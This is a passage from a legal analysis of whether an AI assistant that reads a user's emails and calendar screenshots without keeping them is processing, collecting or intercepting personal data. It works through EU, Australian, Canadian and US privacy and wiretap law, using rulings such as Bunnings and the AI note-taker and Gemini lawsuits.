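A better objection starts from the exception that the German court preserved for data that a telephone surveillance system picks up for purely technical reasons and drops. Maya's assistant needed only 3 emails. It opened the other 37 only because the search returned them, their contents were irrelevant to its task, and it discarded them immediately. On this view, the exception should cover those 37 emails too.

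The comparison fails for most of the emails because of the argument that changed the German judges' minds in 2018. The agent opened each message to find out whether it said anything about the friends' free evenings. Reading the useless emails was a necessary part of the search, just as scanning innocent drivers' plates was a necessary part of the police check. Until the model had read a message, that message was of as much interest to the search as any other.

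Some of what entered the context window fits the exception better. The agent needs only the evenings from Maya's calendar, but a screenshot also captures a colleague's name in a ten o'clock morning appointment, only because that appointment is also on the screen. If a notification from her sister popped up while the software took the screenshot, the software captured it by accident. In both cases, the data falls outside the agent's aim.

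Even for these, the developer would struggle to meet the other conditions. The court required that the data leave no trace, which rules out a prompt cache that holds something derived from the screenshot for half an hour. It is also hard to show that an appointment in the context window had no influence on the output, since the model can draw on every earlier token when it produces the next one. The developer could make a far stronger case for any part of the screenshot that a program crops out before the model receives it.

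The more basic problem is that the exception belongs to German constitutional law, where it decides whether the state has interfered with a right. Article 4(2) of the GDPR contains nothing similar. An operation on personal data counts as processing whether or not the organisation wanted the data, though its lack of interest may affect how heavy its duties are. The German court itself described number-plate scanning as processing of personal data before it considered whether the scanning interfered with a right.

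### If the provider cannot identify anyone

The model provider might object that, because it has never heard of Maya or her friends, the text passing through its chips is not personal data for the provider. The Court of Justice gave this argument some support in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), Case C-413/23 P.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017. It then asked Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were due compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy valuing the bank, which never received the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would get their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who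 oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

The Court of Justice first held that a comment expressing someone's opinion relates to that person. *Pseudonymised data*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the Court as saying that personal opinions, as an expression of a person's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked" to their author. So if one of Maya's friends emails that she is dreading the dinner, the email is information about the friend as well as the dinner.

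The next part helps providers, because pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not always personal data for everyone. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), a commentary on a law firm's blog, they fall outside the definition for Deloitte only if Deloitte cannot undo the coding and the coding also prevents it from working out who wrote a comment in some other way, such as by checking it against other information.

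Finally, the Court looked at the duty to tell people who will receive their data. It assessed this duty from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. The SRB knew who the authors were, so it could not avoid the duty by pointing out that Deloitte did not know.

A provider that receives Maya's emails unaltered cannot rely on this ruling. The messages include senders' names and addresses, which identify people directly, whether or not any employee of the provider tries to identify them. The provider might be able to rely on it if the firm behind the assistant replaced every name and address with a code before sending the text, and kept the key. But the emails would still contain clues, such as a workplace, a street or a clinic that treats patients on Tuesdays, and the provider would have to be unable to identify anyone from them. The legal test is which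 means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A company that owns a powerful language model with access to web search has unusually good means of identifying people, and those means are getting cheaper.

Even if this argument succeeded, it would also free only the provider from data protection duties. The firm holds the key and Maya's login, so the data remain personal for the firm, which must still tell people who receives their data.

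### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, presented on 19 November 2025, would write a version of this approach into the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, one aim of changing the definition of personal data was to give AI companies more flexibility. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the proposed wording in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because someone who might receive it later could identify the person.

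Recital 26 of the GDPR currently counts the means that the controller "or another person" is likely to use to identify someone, while the Commission's text counts only the organisation's own means. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data can be personal for a company that cannot identify anyone, if it makes the data available to others who can. Suppose a model provider works with coded emails and its agent sends a coded booking request to a restaurant that knows who the guest is. The provider may well be handling personal data under the existing case law, but probably would not be under the Commission's sentence about later recipients.

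In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change. In the press release on their joint opinion, they argued that it conflicted with the Court's judgments and would leave much less information protected (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). A commentary in the National Law Review disagrees, arguing that the Court has long judged identifiability from the position of the particular organisation, that *EDPS v SRB* confirms this, and that the Commission therefore did not pick a single sentence from a single judgment. The commentary is right about the general approach, but the regulators have the stronger argument on the final sentence, since the Court has looked at what recipients can do when a company passes data to them.

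EU governments sided with the regulators in the common position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data, having opposed the change since February, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. New wording would clarify when a person counts as identifiable and what pseudonymisation achieves, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

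An accompanying note from the Council of the EU describes how a new Article 29a could do this. The article would move parts of recitals 26 and 28, which courts use only as guidance, into the GDPR's binding text, and would instruct the EDPB to set out when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. A draft recital in another Council document repeats the Court's point that pseudonymised data need not be personal for everyone. The governments would keep the *SRB* ruling without the Commission's shortcut.

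None of this was law by early December 2026. The Parliament must have its own position before it can begin negotiations with the governments, and its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for preparing one. In late November, MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* (2026) listed no vote by either committee. It did list a vote on 10 November by the internal market committee, but only on an advisory opinion. The existing definition therefore still applies, and anyone who must judge an agent now should use it.

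Even the Commission's version would leave "any operation" in Article 4(2) unchanged. The dispute is about whose data count as personal, and for whom. Nobody in these negotiations has proposed that reading should no longer count as processing if the reader keeps nothing.

### Maya's run under the test

The definitions cover every step of Maya's run. The labels in the middle column are one reasonable choice from the GDPR's list of operations, and a different choice would make little difference, because any operation on personal data counts as processing.

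| Step | Operation | Whose personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Maya types a request that names two friends | Collection | Maya's and the friends' |
| The software sends their names to the mail search | Use, disclosure | The friends' |
| The mail service returns 40 emails | Retrieval | The 15 senders' and those of anyone they mention |
| The model runs with the emails in its context window | Consultation, use | The same people's |
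| The software takes 6 screenshots of the calendar | Collection | Maya's and those of everyone in her calendar |
| The agent answers "Thursday" | Use | Maya's and the friends' |
| The software clears its working memory | Erasure | Everyone's |

Strictly, processing begins before the first search result arrives, because the request contains two people's names. The sentence about hospital treatment is processed as soon as the mail service returns it, whether or not it affects the answer. That sentence is also health data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules.

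The agent's answer doesn't support the claim that it "doesn't use personal data". A weekday on its own seems to be about nobody, but Maya asked when two particular people could meet her, so "Thursday" tells her something about both of them. Even if the answer had contained no personal data, the agent would still have used personal data earlier in the run.

Who is responsible for this processing is a separate question. Maya may be exempt if she handles the data purely for her own private purposes, but that exemption does not cover the companies that supply the assistant. If her employer had provided the assistant for her work, the employer would be the controller and could not escape the law on the ground that the agent keeps nothing, just as the Czech ministry could not with the app.

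Keeping nothing still helps a company in that position. It leaves no copies for a hacker to steal or a court to order preserved, and it makes the processing easier to justify, as the German judges recognised when they considered that a number plate spent only seconds in the system. The company still has to find a legal ground for reading the emails and check that the agent read no more of them than it needed. The Czech court faced the same two questions about čTečka after the ruling.

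## Deciding under laws that speak of collecting or keeping

Some privacy statutes outside Europe impose duties on "collecting" personal information, and a few define collecting in terms of making a record. A developer who deletes everything has a better argument under that wording than under the GDPR's "any operation", because reading an email and making a record of it seem to be different acts. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings made this argument to a tribunal in a case about images of shoppers' faces, which its computers held for about four milliseconds.

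### The Australian definition and the Bunnings system

Under Australia's Privacy Act 1988, an organisation collects personal information only if it collects it "for inclusion in a record or generally available publication". The duties in the Act's thirteen Australian Privacy Principles depend on that step. If a "record" has to be something that lasts, the Act applies only when information is kept, so it doesn't cover Maya's run if the developer keeps nothing.

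Bunnings used facial recognition between November 2018 and November 2021 to spot people it linked to theft or violence. According to *To scan or not to scan*, an account of the case by the law firm Pointon Partners, the system began with a two-month trial in one store and later ran in 62 that the company considered high-risk. The trial store probably explains why some sources give 62 stores and others 63.

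1. Cameras filmed everyone who came in and captured their faces.
2. Software turned each face into a vector set, a list of numbers describing its features.
3. A server compared those numbers with a database of known offenders and other people the company considered a threat. It did this in RAM, the working memory a computer uses while a program runs.
4. If the numbers matched, an employee received an alert and compared the two pictures before anyone acted. If they did not, the system deleted the shopper's data, on average within 4.17 milliseconds.

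In October 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Act by collecting people's information, even if briefly, without consent or proper notice. According to *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, the announcement from her office (OAIC), the system had probably captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considers such decisions afresh, to overturn her findings.

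### Why four milliseconds was enough

Bunnings accepted that it had collected information about the people in its database but denied collecting any about the other shoppers. It argued that the cameras belonged to a separate video system, so the facial recognition software had collected nothing itself. It also described the vector sets and the matching as steps towards deciding whether to collect. Finally, it pointed out that the system was meant to keep unmatched people out of any record, whereas the Act refers to collecting information for inclusion in one.

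The Tribunal rejected all three arguments on 4 February 2026 in *Bunnings Group Limited and Privacy Commissioner*, case 130 of that year. It treated the cameras as an integral part of the system because the vector sets came from their pictures. According to *Bunnings' use of facial recognition*, by Sparke Helmore, another law firm, the second argument failed because an organisation can collect information by creating it, as Bunnings did when it turned faces into numbers.

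The answer to the third argument matters most for agents. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, the Tribunal accepted that RAM qualifies as a record. Because Bunnings had put the faces there to compare them, it had collected them, however soon it deleted them. In paragraph 59 the Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that there is "no minimum temporal threshold for collection", which Bunnings had conceded, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*.

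This reading arguably leaves the statutory phrase with little effect. A program has to load data into memory before it can do anything with them, so if memory is a record, almost everything a computer reads is "for inclusion in a record". Parliament presumably meant those words to exclude something. But they still exclude a security guard who recognises a thief and writes nothing down, much as the GDPR leaves out manual handling that involves no filing system. The Act's definition of a record also supports the Tribunal's reading, because it includes "an electronic or other device" and doesn't require the device to hold anything for long.

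The ruling has more weight than an ordinary tribunal decision because the Tribunal designated it a guidance decision, which members who are not judges must take into account in similar cases. In March 2026, the Commissioner announced in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not appealed. She had lost on consent, but the Tribunal left in place her finding that the Act covers technologies that hold personal data for "mere milliseconds". A court could still read the definition more narrowly in a later case.

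### What quick deletion did achieve

Bunnings lost on collection but won the larger part of the case. Australian organisations normally need consent to collect sensitive information, and the Tribunal held that an image of a face becomes sensitive information as soon as a camera captures it for automated identification. Bunnings could hardly ask every shopper for consent, so it relied on an exception for organisations that have reason to suspect unlawful activity affecting their business and reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary to deal with it.

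To judge whether the belief was reasonable, the Tribunal looked at whether the system suited the problem, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the intrusion was proportionate to the benefit. The system had produced several hundred alerts, and staff checked each match. The Tribunal found that no other measure could reliably pick out repeat offenders in very large stores that have several entrances and sell goods such as axes. The Commissioner weighed the same three factors and reached the opposite conclusion, but the Tribunal had to decide only whether Bunnings' belief was reasonable, not whose opinion was better.

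Deleting the data after 4.17 milliseconds did not take the system outside the Act, but it helped to justify the system, as immediate deletion had in the German number-plate case. The quick deletion left attackers little opportunity to steal the data, and both sides agreed that nobody could rebuild a face from what remained in RAM.

The exception did not excuse Bunnings from telling shoppers that it was collecting sensitive information about them. One of its notices mentioned only video surveillance, and another said that surveillance "may include facial recognition", which the Tribunal thought too vague. The company's privacy policies did not mention the system at all. Bunnings said that publicity would help offenders, but the Tribunal replied that advance warning can deter them. It also faulted the company for never doing a formal, documented assessment of the privacy risks.

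Bunnings plans to bring the technology back in South Australia in early 2027 and then extend it progressively across the country, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*.

### Maya's run in Australia

Under the Tribunal's reasoning, the firm behind Maya's assistant collects all 40 emails and all 6 screenshots. Its server holds them in memory to assemble the context window, just as the Bunnings server held faces to compare them. It doesn't matter that 37 of the emails turned out to be useless, since most of the faces were useless to Bunnings. The model provider may also be collecting them, because the Australian Act has no separate category of processor.

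Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that advises businesses on privacy, thinks the ruling closes a perceived loophole for AI developers who process data without saving a copy. That goes a little beyond what the Tribunal decided, since the case was about faces and a system built to identify people. But the Tribunal's reasoning could easily extend to emails, because its view that RAM is a record does not depend on what the RAM contains.

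The sentence about hospital treatment causes the most difficulty. Health information is sensitive, so the firm needs the friend's consent or an exception, and the exception Bunnings used does not cover an assistant arranging a dinner. Under the Act, an organisation solicits personal information if it requests a kind of information that includes it. The agent requested every email matching the two friends' names, which may count as soliciting the medical details even though the firm never asked for them specifically. A strict reader could conclude that the firm needed the friend's consent before its software opened the message, a requirement few email tools would meet.

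The firm may be exempt for a reason unrelated to whether it keeps data. The Act leaves out most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. It also doesn't apply to Maya, who is using the assistant for her own social life. Neither exemption covers a large model provider.

### Faces in Canadian shopping malls

Canadian privacy commissioners had reached a similar view of momentary data in 2020. In July 2018 somebody posted a photograph of a shop directory in a Calgary mall with lines of code on its screen, including "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had put cameras behind its directory screens, and that summer it used them with software in 12 malls to estimate visitors' age and gender.

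Cadillac Fairview said that there was no collection because nothing was "captured". The *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020), conducted by the federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners, describes how the company's software photographed each face, held the picture in memory for a few milliseconds, converted it into a numerical representation and overwrote it. The company had told investigators that it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender. But when they examined the database of its supplier, Mappedin, they found 5,061,324 representations of faces on a decommissioned server. Mappedin could not explain why it had stored them, because the person who wrote the code had left.

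The commissioners held that Cadillac Fairview had collected both the stored numbers and the pictures that lasted milliseconds. The company had cited a white paper from Ontario's privacy commissioner to argue that the software recorded no personal information. The commissioners rejected this because the paper dealt with an Ontario law under which only "recorded" information can be personal, and the three laws in this case have no such requirement. They added that the software had recorded the faces anyway, since it had to capture a digital image before it could process one.

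The company also submitted a report by an engineering professor it had hired. He reviewed parts of the code and concluded that the software reported no personal information, but the investigators found that the software did more than the company had described.

The commissioners also had to address an earlier case, *Morgan v. Alta Flights*, in which an employer hid a tape recorder that failed to record. The court found no collection because the device had captured nothing. The commissioners thought this irrelevant to software that did capture faces. The case suggests that an agent's mail search collects data only if it succeeds.

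The finding about the momentary pictures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commissioners would have found a collection anyway from the five million stored representations. Cadillac Fairview had already stopped using the software but never accepted their reading of the law, and the law firm BLG (2020) called the decision "confounding".

Ontario's law has the stricter wording, covering only "recorded information". In 2024, students at the University of Waterloo complained after a snack machine displayed an error message naming a facial recognition program. Even under that wording, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) concluded that the machines had captured identifiable faces and so collected personal information.

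New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner took a similar approach to Foodstuffs' trial of facial recognition in supermarkets. The system deleted 99.999% of unmatched images within a minute. Buddle Findlay's *When A Millisecond Matters* explains that the Commissioner treated this deletion as a safeguard that helped to justify the collection, and didn't ask whether it meant that no collection had taken place.

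Under Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the firm behind Maya's assistant probably collects the emails when they reach its server's memory and uses them when the model runs. Maya's own use is exempt because it is personal.

### California counts access as collection

California's Consumer Privacy Act is much clearer, because it defines collecting as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information by any means. Opening an email is accessing it, so access triggers the Act even though the Act speaks of collecting. A business covered by the Act therefore collects personal information from any Californians among the senders during Maya's run, even if it stores nothing.

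The same Act lists "short-term, transient use" as a business purpose, meaning an accepted reason for a business or its service provider to use information that the Act already covers. A developer could easily mistake this for an exemption. The purpose applies only if the business does not disclose the information to another third party, build a profile of the person, or alter that person's experience beyond the current interaction. It fits Maya's data better than her friends' data, because she is interacting with the assistant and they are not. The developer would do better to rely on another purpose on the list, performing services.

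Keeping nothing reduces what a Californian business must do later. The Act doesn't require the business to retain information that it would ordinarily discard, so if the friend asks for a copy of her data, it may have none to give. Its privacy policy would still have to list the kinds of information it collects. The contents of emails count as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and the Act also treats inferences about people as personal information.

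The Act mainly covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million and companies that trade in personal information on a large scale, so it may not apply to the small firm behind the assistant.

### Health data and the mere carrier

How long a company holds data matters more under the US health-privacy rules made under HIPAA, a 1996 law. The rules apply to health providers, insurers and their "business associates", companies that create, receive, maintain or transmit patient information for them. A hospital must have a contract protecting the information with each business associate. The Department of Health and Human Services exempts mere conduits, such as the postal service, couriers and internet providers.

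When the department revised the rules in 2013, it explained that a conduit has only a transient opportunity to see patient information, while a storage company has a persistent one. An internet provider can therefore hold a message briefly while passing it on without becoming a business associate. A company that stores patient files is a business associate even if it never opens them, and guidance from 2016 extends this to cloud companies that hold only encrypted files and have no key.

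An AI provider that stores nothing still doesn't qualify as a conduit. A carrier looks at the contents only occasionally, when delivery requires it, but a language model has to process all the text to produce an answer. A company comes under these rules if it keeps the data, even without reading it, or if it routinely reads the data without keeping it.

HIPAA does not apply to Maya's run, because the friend told Maya about the treatment herself and the assistant isn't working for a hospital. If a hospital receptionist used the same assistant to arrange appointments, the model provider would be a business associate, even with zero data retention.

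### The app stores' labels

Apple's and Google's rules for the privacy labels in their app stores come closest to treating data as collected only when it is kept. These are company rules and do not decide what the law requires, but many people rely on the labels to see whether an app "collects" their data.

Apple defines collecting as sending data off the device in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for longer than necessary "to service the transmitted request in real time". If a server discards the data immediately after answering, the developer doesn't have to declare it. Google uses the term "ephemeral" for data held only in memory and for no longer than a specific request needs. Its example is a weather app that sends a user's location to fetch the forecast and doesn't store it. Google asks developers to report such data on its form but leaves it off the label that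 users see.

Suppose Maya uses the assistant through a phone app. If the model provider keeps ordinary abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, the app collects her emails under both companies' definitions. If the developer has zero data retention and keeps no logs of its own, her emails could pass through the app's servers without being listed on either label.

The prompt cache makes this less certain. A cache entry that lasts half an hour is meant to speed up later requests, so it outlives the request that created it. The developer could answer that Maya made a single request, "find an evening", and that the cache served the dozen calls needed to fulfil it. That argument works for a cache that disappears when the task ends, but not for one that remains for hours afterwards. Google's definition is also stricter about where the data are stored, and OpenAI may write cache entries to storage.

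Apple has a separate rule that applies whether or not the data is kept. Since November 2025, its review guidelines have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. The app asks its user, so Maya could approve a run that reads emails from 15 other people.

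## Deciding under laws on intercepted communications

In some places Maya's approval is not enough, because laws against wiretapping protect both parties to a conversation. Legislators wrote these laws to stop people listening in on telephone lines, and a listener invades a caller's privacy whether or not he takes notes. Liability therefore depends on acquiring or reading a message. In a 1993 case about a secret recording, a California appeals court held that the violation occurred when the recording began and that nothing anyone did afterwards could change that. Similarly, a developer who intercepts an email does not undo the interception by deleting the email a second later.

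Wiretap law can therefore apply when an agent only reads something, but it is much narrower than the GDPR, which covers "any operation" on personal data. Wiretap law covers only communications, usually only while they are in transit, and only readers who are not party to them.

### Four elements in two American statutes

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting a communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. Congress extended the Act to email in 1986. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, applies to anyone who, without the consent of all parties, "reads or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit. A reader can violate either statute without storing anything. People can sue without proving that they lost money, and in California they can claim $5,000 for each violation, which makes class actions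 attractive.

A plaintiff has to show that the outsider acquired the contents of a message. In a suit over tracking pixels in Gap's marketing emails, a judge held that only the communication itself counts, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses CIPA Suit Alleging Use of Email Marketing Pixels* (2025). The time Maya's friend sent the email is probably not contents, but the sentence about hospital treatment is. Companies that track website visits can sometimes win on this element. The developer of an agent that reads emails rarely could, because the agent acquires exactly what the senders wrote.

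The outsider must also have acquired the message while it was in transit. The Wiretap Act distinguishes between an email's transmission, which takes seconds, and its storage in a mailbox, which may last years. Section 631 covers a message that "is being sent from, or received at" a place in California, but judges read its timing requirement strictly. The ruling in *R.C. v. Sussex Publishers* quotes an earlier judge's remark that "while" is the key word in the section.

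A party to a conversation cannot wiretap it, so these laws apply only if the reader is a third party. Maya may read what her friends send her, but it is harder to decide whether the companies behind her assistant count as her instrument or as outsiders.

The two statutes differ most on consent. Under the federal Act, one party's consent is enough unless the interceptor intercepts in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Maya's permission therefore defeats most federal claims. California requires everyone in the conversation to consent, and her friends never did.

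### Google's scanning of Gmail

American judges considered automated reading of email long before AI agents existed. Google used software to scan messages to and from Gmail accounts, at first to choose advertisements and later also to build profiles of its users. Some of the people who sued had no Gmail account and had only exchanged emails with someone who did, which made them bystanders like Maya's friends.

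Google asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013) at the outset, and Judge Lucy Koh mostly refused. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true.

Google relied on an exception for email providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Koh read it narrowly, holding that it covers an interception only if the interception helps to transmit messages or is incidental to transmitting them. She compared Google with Earthlink, an internet provider that had kept receiving and storing mail for a closed account. Earthlink was not liable, because it did this routinely and could not bounce the messages back. Under these two rulings, the exception covered a company that kept emails but not one that read them for its own purposes.

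Google also cited a Senate report on the 1986 law, which explained that providers could monitor streams of messages to route them, since nobody listens in. This reasoning comes close to the claim that machine reading harms no one, but Koh took the passage to protect only the delivery and management of messages. Google warned that her interpretation would outlaw spam filters and email search. She replied that some such features may be instrumental to providing email, and that a provider can ask for consent to the rest. Arranging dinners is not part of delivering email, so an assistant like Maya's would need consent.

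Koh found that neither Gmail users nor the non-Gmail users who corresponded with them had consented. Google's terms mentioned screening out objectionable content, but didn't tell users that Google read their mail to profile them. Google argued that non-Gmail users had implicitly consented because everyone who uses email knows that computers process it. Koh answered that the cases Google cited showed only that a sender accepts the recipient's own recording of a message. Extending this to a company that handles the message in between, she wrote, would "eviscerate the rule against interception".

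She also held that section 631 covers email, but dismissed the claim under section 632, which protects confidential conversations from eavesdropping and recording. A sender knows that the recipient can forward an email to anyone, so Koh concluded that the sender could not reasonably expect it to stay confidential. The two conclusions are compatible, because accepting the risk that Maya will pass on a message does not authorise a company to read it first.

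The ruling helps Maya's friends on consent but helps them less on the other issues. Koh never held that Google had broken the law, and in 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class. Google's use of the emails for its own advertising business also mattered at nearly every step of her reasoning, and an assistant that reads an email only to answer Maya has a different purpose.

### The user's tool or a third party

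Most companies now buy such software from a vendor instead of writing it, so the main dispute under section 631 has become the vendor's legal position. Federal trial judges in California have decided it in two incompatible ways.

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), Noom, a weight-loss company, had used software from a vendor, FullStory, to record what visitors did on its website. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because it supplied a tool for Noom to analyse its own data, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data for itself. FullStory's role was like that of a shop that sells a tape recorder to one party to a conversation. Lawyers call this reasoning the extension test.

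In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge in the same district rejected that reasoning. Javier had filled in a form on an insurance company's website while a vendor's software recorded the session. The judge thought it was enough that the vendor was able to use the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Section 631 treats reading a message and using what was learned from it as separate wrongs, so a plaintiff who complains of reading should not also have to prove use. The judge relied on a 1985 decision of the California Supreme Court about a wife who asked her lawyer to listen on an extension phone while she talked to her husband. That court found that the wife's invitation did not excuse the lawyer, and it objected to an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

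The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this capability test to AI in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. Callers to companies such as Verizon sued over a Google product that answers customer-service calls itself or supports a human agent. That support includes sending the human agent a transcript of the caller's earlier exchange with the virtual agent, according to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025). The court dismissed the first complaint with permission to amend it, then let the amended case proceed on 10 February 2025. The judge adopted the reasoning in *Javier*, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen concluded in *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) that capability alone may be enough, whatever the vendor actually does.

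Six months later, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a similar suit, *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), over an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone. She too applied the capability test rather than the extension test, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

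The text of section 631 better supports *Javier*, since it prohibits reading and doesn't mention the reader's purpose. But it doesn't mention capability either, and almost any company that runs software on its own servers could copy what passes through. A strict capability test would therefore treat nearly every cloud service as an outsider. The extension test has the opposite weakness, because it would let a company listen to strangers' conversations as long as it did so on a customer's behalf. These rulings do not bind other judges, so the result can depend on which judge hears the case.

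Under the extension test, deleting each email after the run is good evidence that the vendor has no use of its own for it. Deletion helps much less under the capability test, because the vendor could have kept the email. A contract that forbids training on customers' data has the same limit, because the vendor would still be able to train on the data. To pass the capability test, the developer would have to show that the system itself prevents anyone from diverting a copy.

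Federal claims depend more on purpose. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a Wiretap Act claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* but allowed the plaintiff to try again. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the court distinguished the case from ones in which companies used intercepted content for targeted advertising, a business aim separate from the core service. Koh made much the same distinction in 2013.

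### Note-takers and Gemini

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes how the suits had moved well beyond call centres by August 2026. Meeting assistants became a prominent target because they capture what everyone in a meeting says, though usually only one participant has chosen to use them.

Otter.ai, which sends a visible bot into online meetings to transcribe them, argued that it merely serves the person who turned it on and so cannot be a third party. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed under the Wiretap Act, the California statute and an Illinois biometric data law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer hacking claims, and Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs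 had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy.

According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court relied on allegations that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its models and services. Keeping data was not an element of the claim, but it helped to show that Otter was acting for itself. A vendor that could prove it kept nothing would have had a stronger defense against this complaint.

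Granola records meetings from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no bot appears, and the plaintiffs say the company advertises this. Granola can post a notice in the meeting's chat, but only if the user switches the feature on, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* says Granola is in a weaker position than Otter on notice, because Otter at least sends a visible bot into the meeting. The plaintiffs also allege that on some plans the company uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer objects. Participants without a Granola account have no way to object.

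To succeed on their federal claim, the plaintiffs must overcome the consent of the user who turned Granola on. They rely on the exception for interceptions that have a criminal or tortious purpose, arguing that Granola's breaches of California law and other laws supply that purpose. The exception requires a wrong independent of the interception. If failing to get the consent California requires were enough, the federal rule that one person's consent is sufficient would have little effect in states that require everyone's agreement.

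*Thele v. Google* is the closest of these cases to Maya's, because it concerns AI that reads email. Two users allege that Google switched on Gemini, its AI model, by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm. These two listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" read, but they did not identify anything it did read. Wen (2026), a litigator, takes the decision to mean that what an AI tool could do is not enough. The judge added that the plaintiffs could not seek an order against future harm, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off.

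*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025), published in a Maine law school's journal, had predicted trouble of this kind. It pointed to *Popa*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that routine tracking causes no concrete harm if it collects nothing embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private. But *Thele* does not refute the capability test in *Javier* and *Ambriz*, where the plaintiffs said that a vendor had received their words and the judges discussed what it could do with them. The *Thele* plaintiffs had not shown that Gemini received any of their words.

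The users filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users filed amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). Another plaintiff, Thompson, called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI voice agent made by SoundHound. She brought only state claims in a state court. Bleicher and Landis suggest that she did so because state courts can be less strict about harm.

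The rulings in the table decided only whether claims could proceed, not whether anyone broke the law.

| Case | What the AI does | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Answers customer-service calls and assists staff | Judge refused to dismiss, February 2025 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Takes pizza orders by phone | Judge refused to dismiss, August 2025 |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Transcribes meetings through a visible bot | Main claims allowed to proceed, August 2026 |
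| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Transcribes meetings without a bot | Complaint filed, July 2026 |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Answers a restaurant's phone | Complaint filed in state court |
| *Thele v. Google* | Analyses Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed July 2026, amended complaint filed in August |

In November 2026, O'Brien reported another suit under Pennsylvania's wiretap law, over health-care providers' use of AI (*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

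### Confidential communications in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that applies alongside the GDPR, has one rule for messages and another for devices. The rule for messages, Article 5(1), requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting or surveilling communications without the consent of the users concerned. Storage is only one of the prohibited acts, so reading a message without storing it can also breach the rule. Because the text refers to "users" in the plural, the natural reading is that both sender and recipient must consent, as in California.

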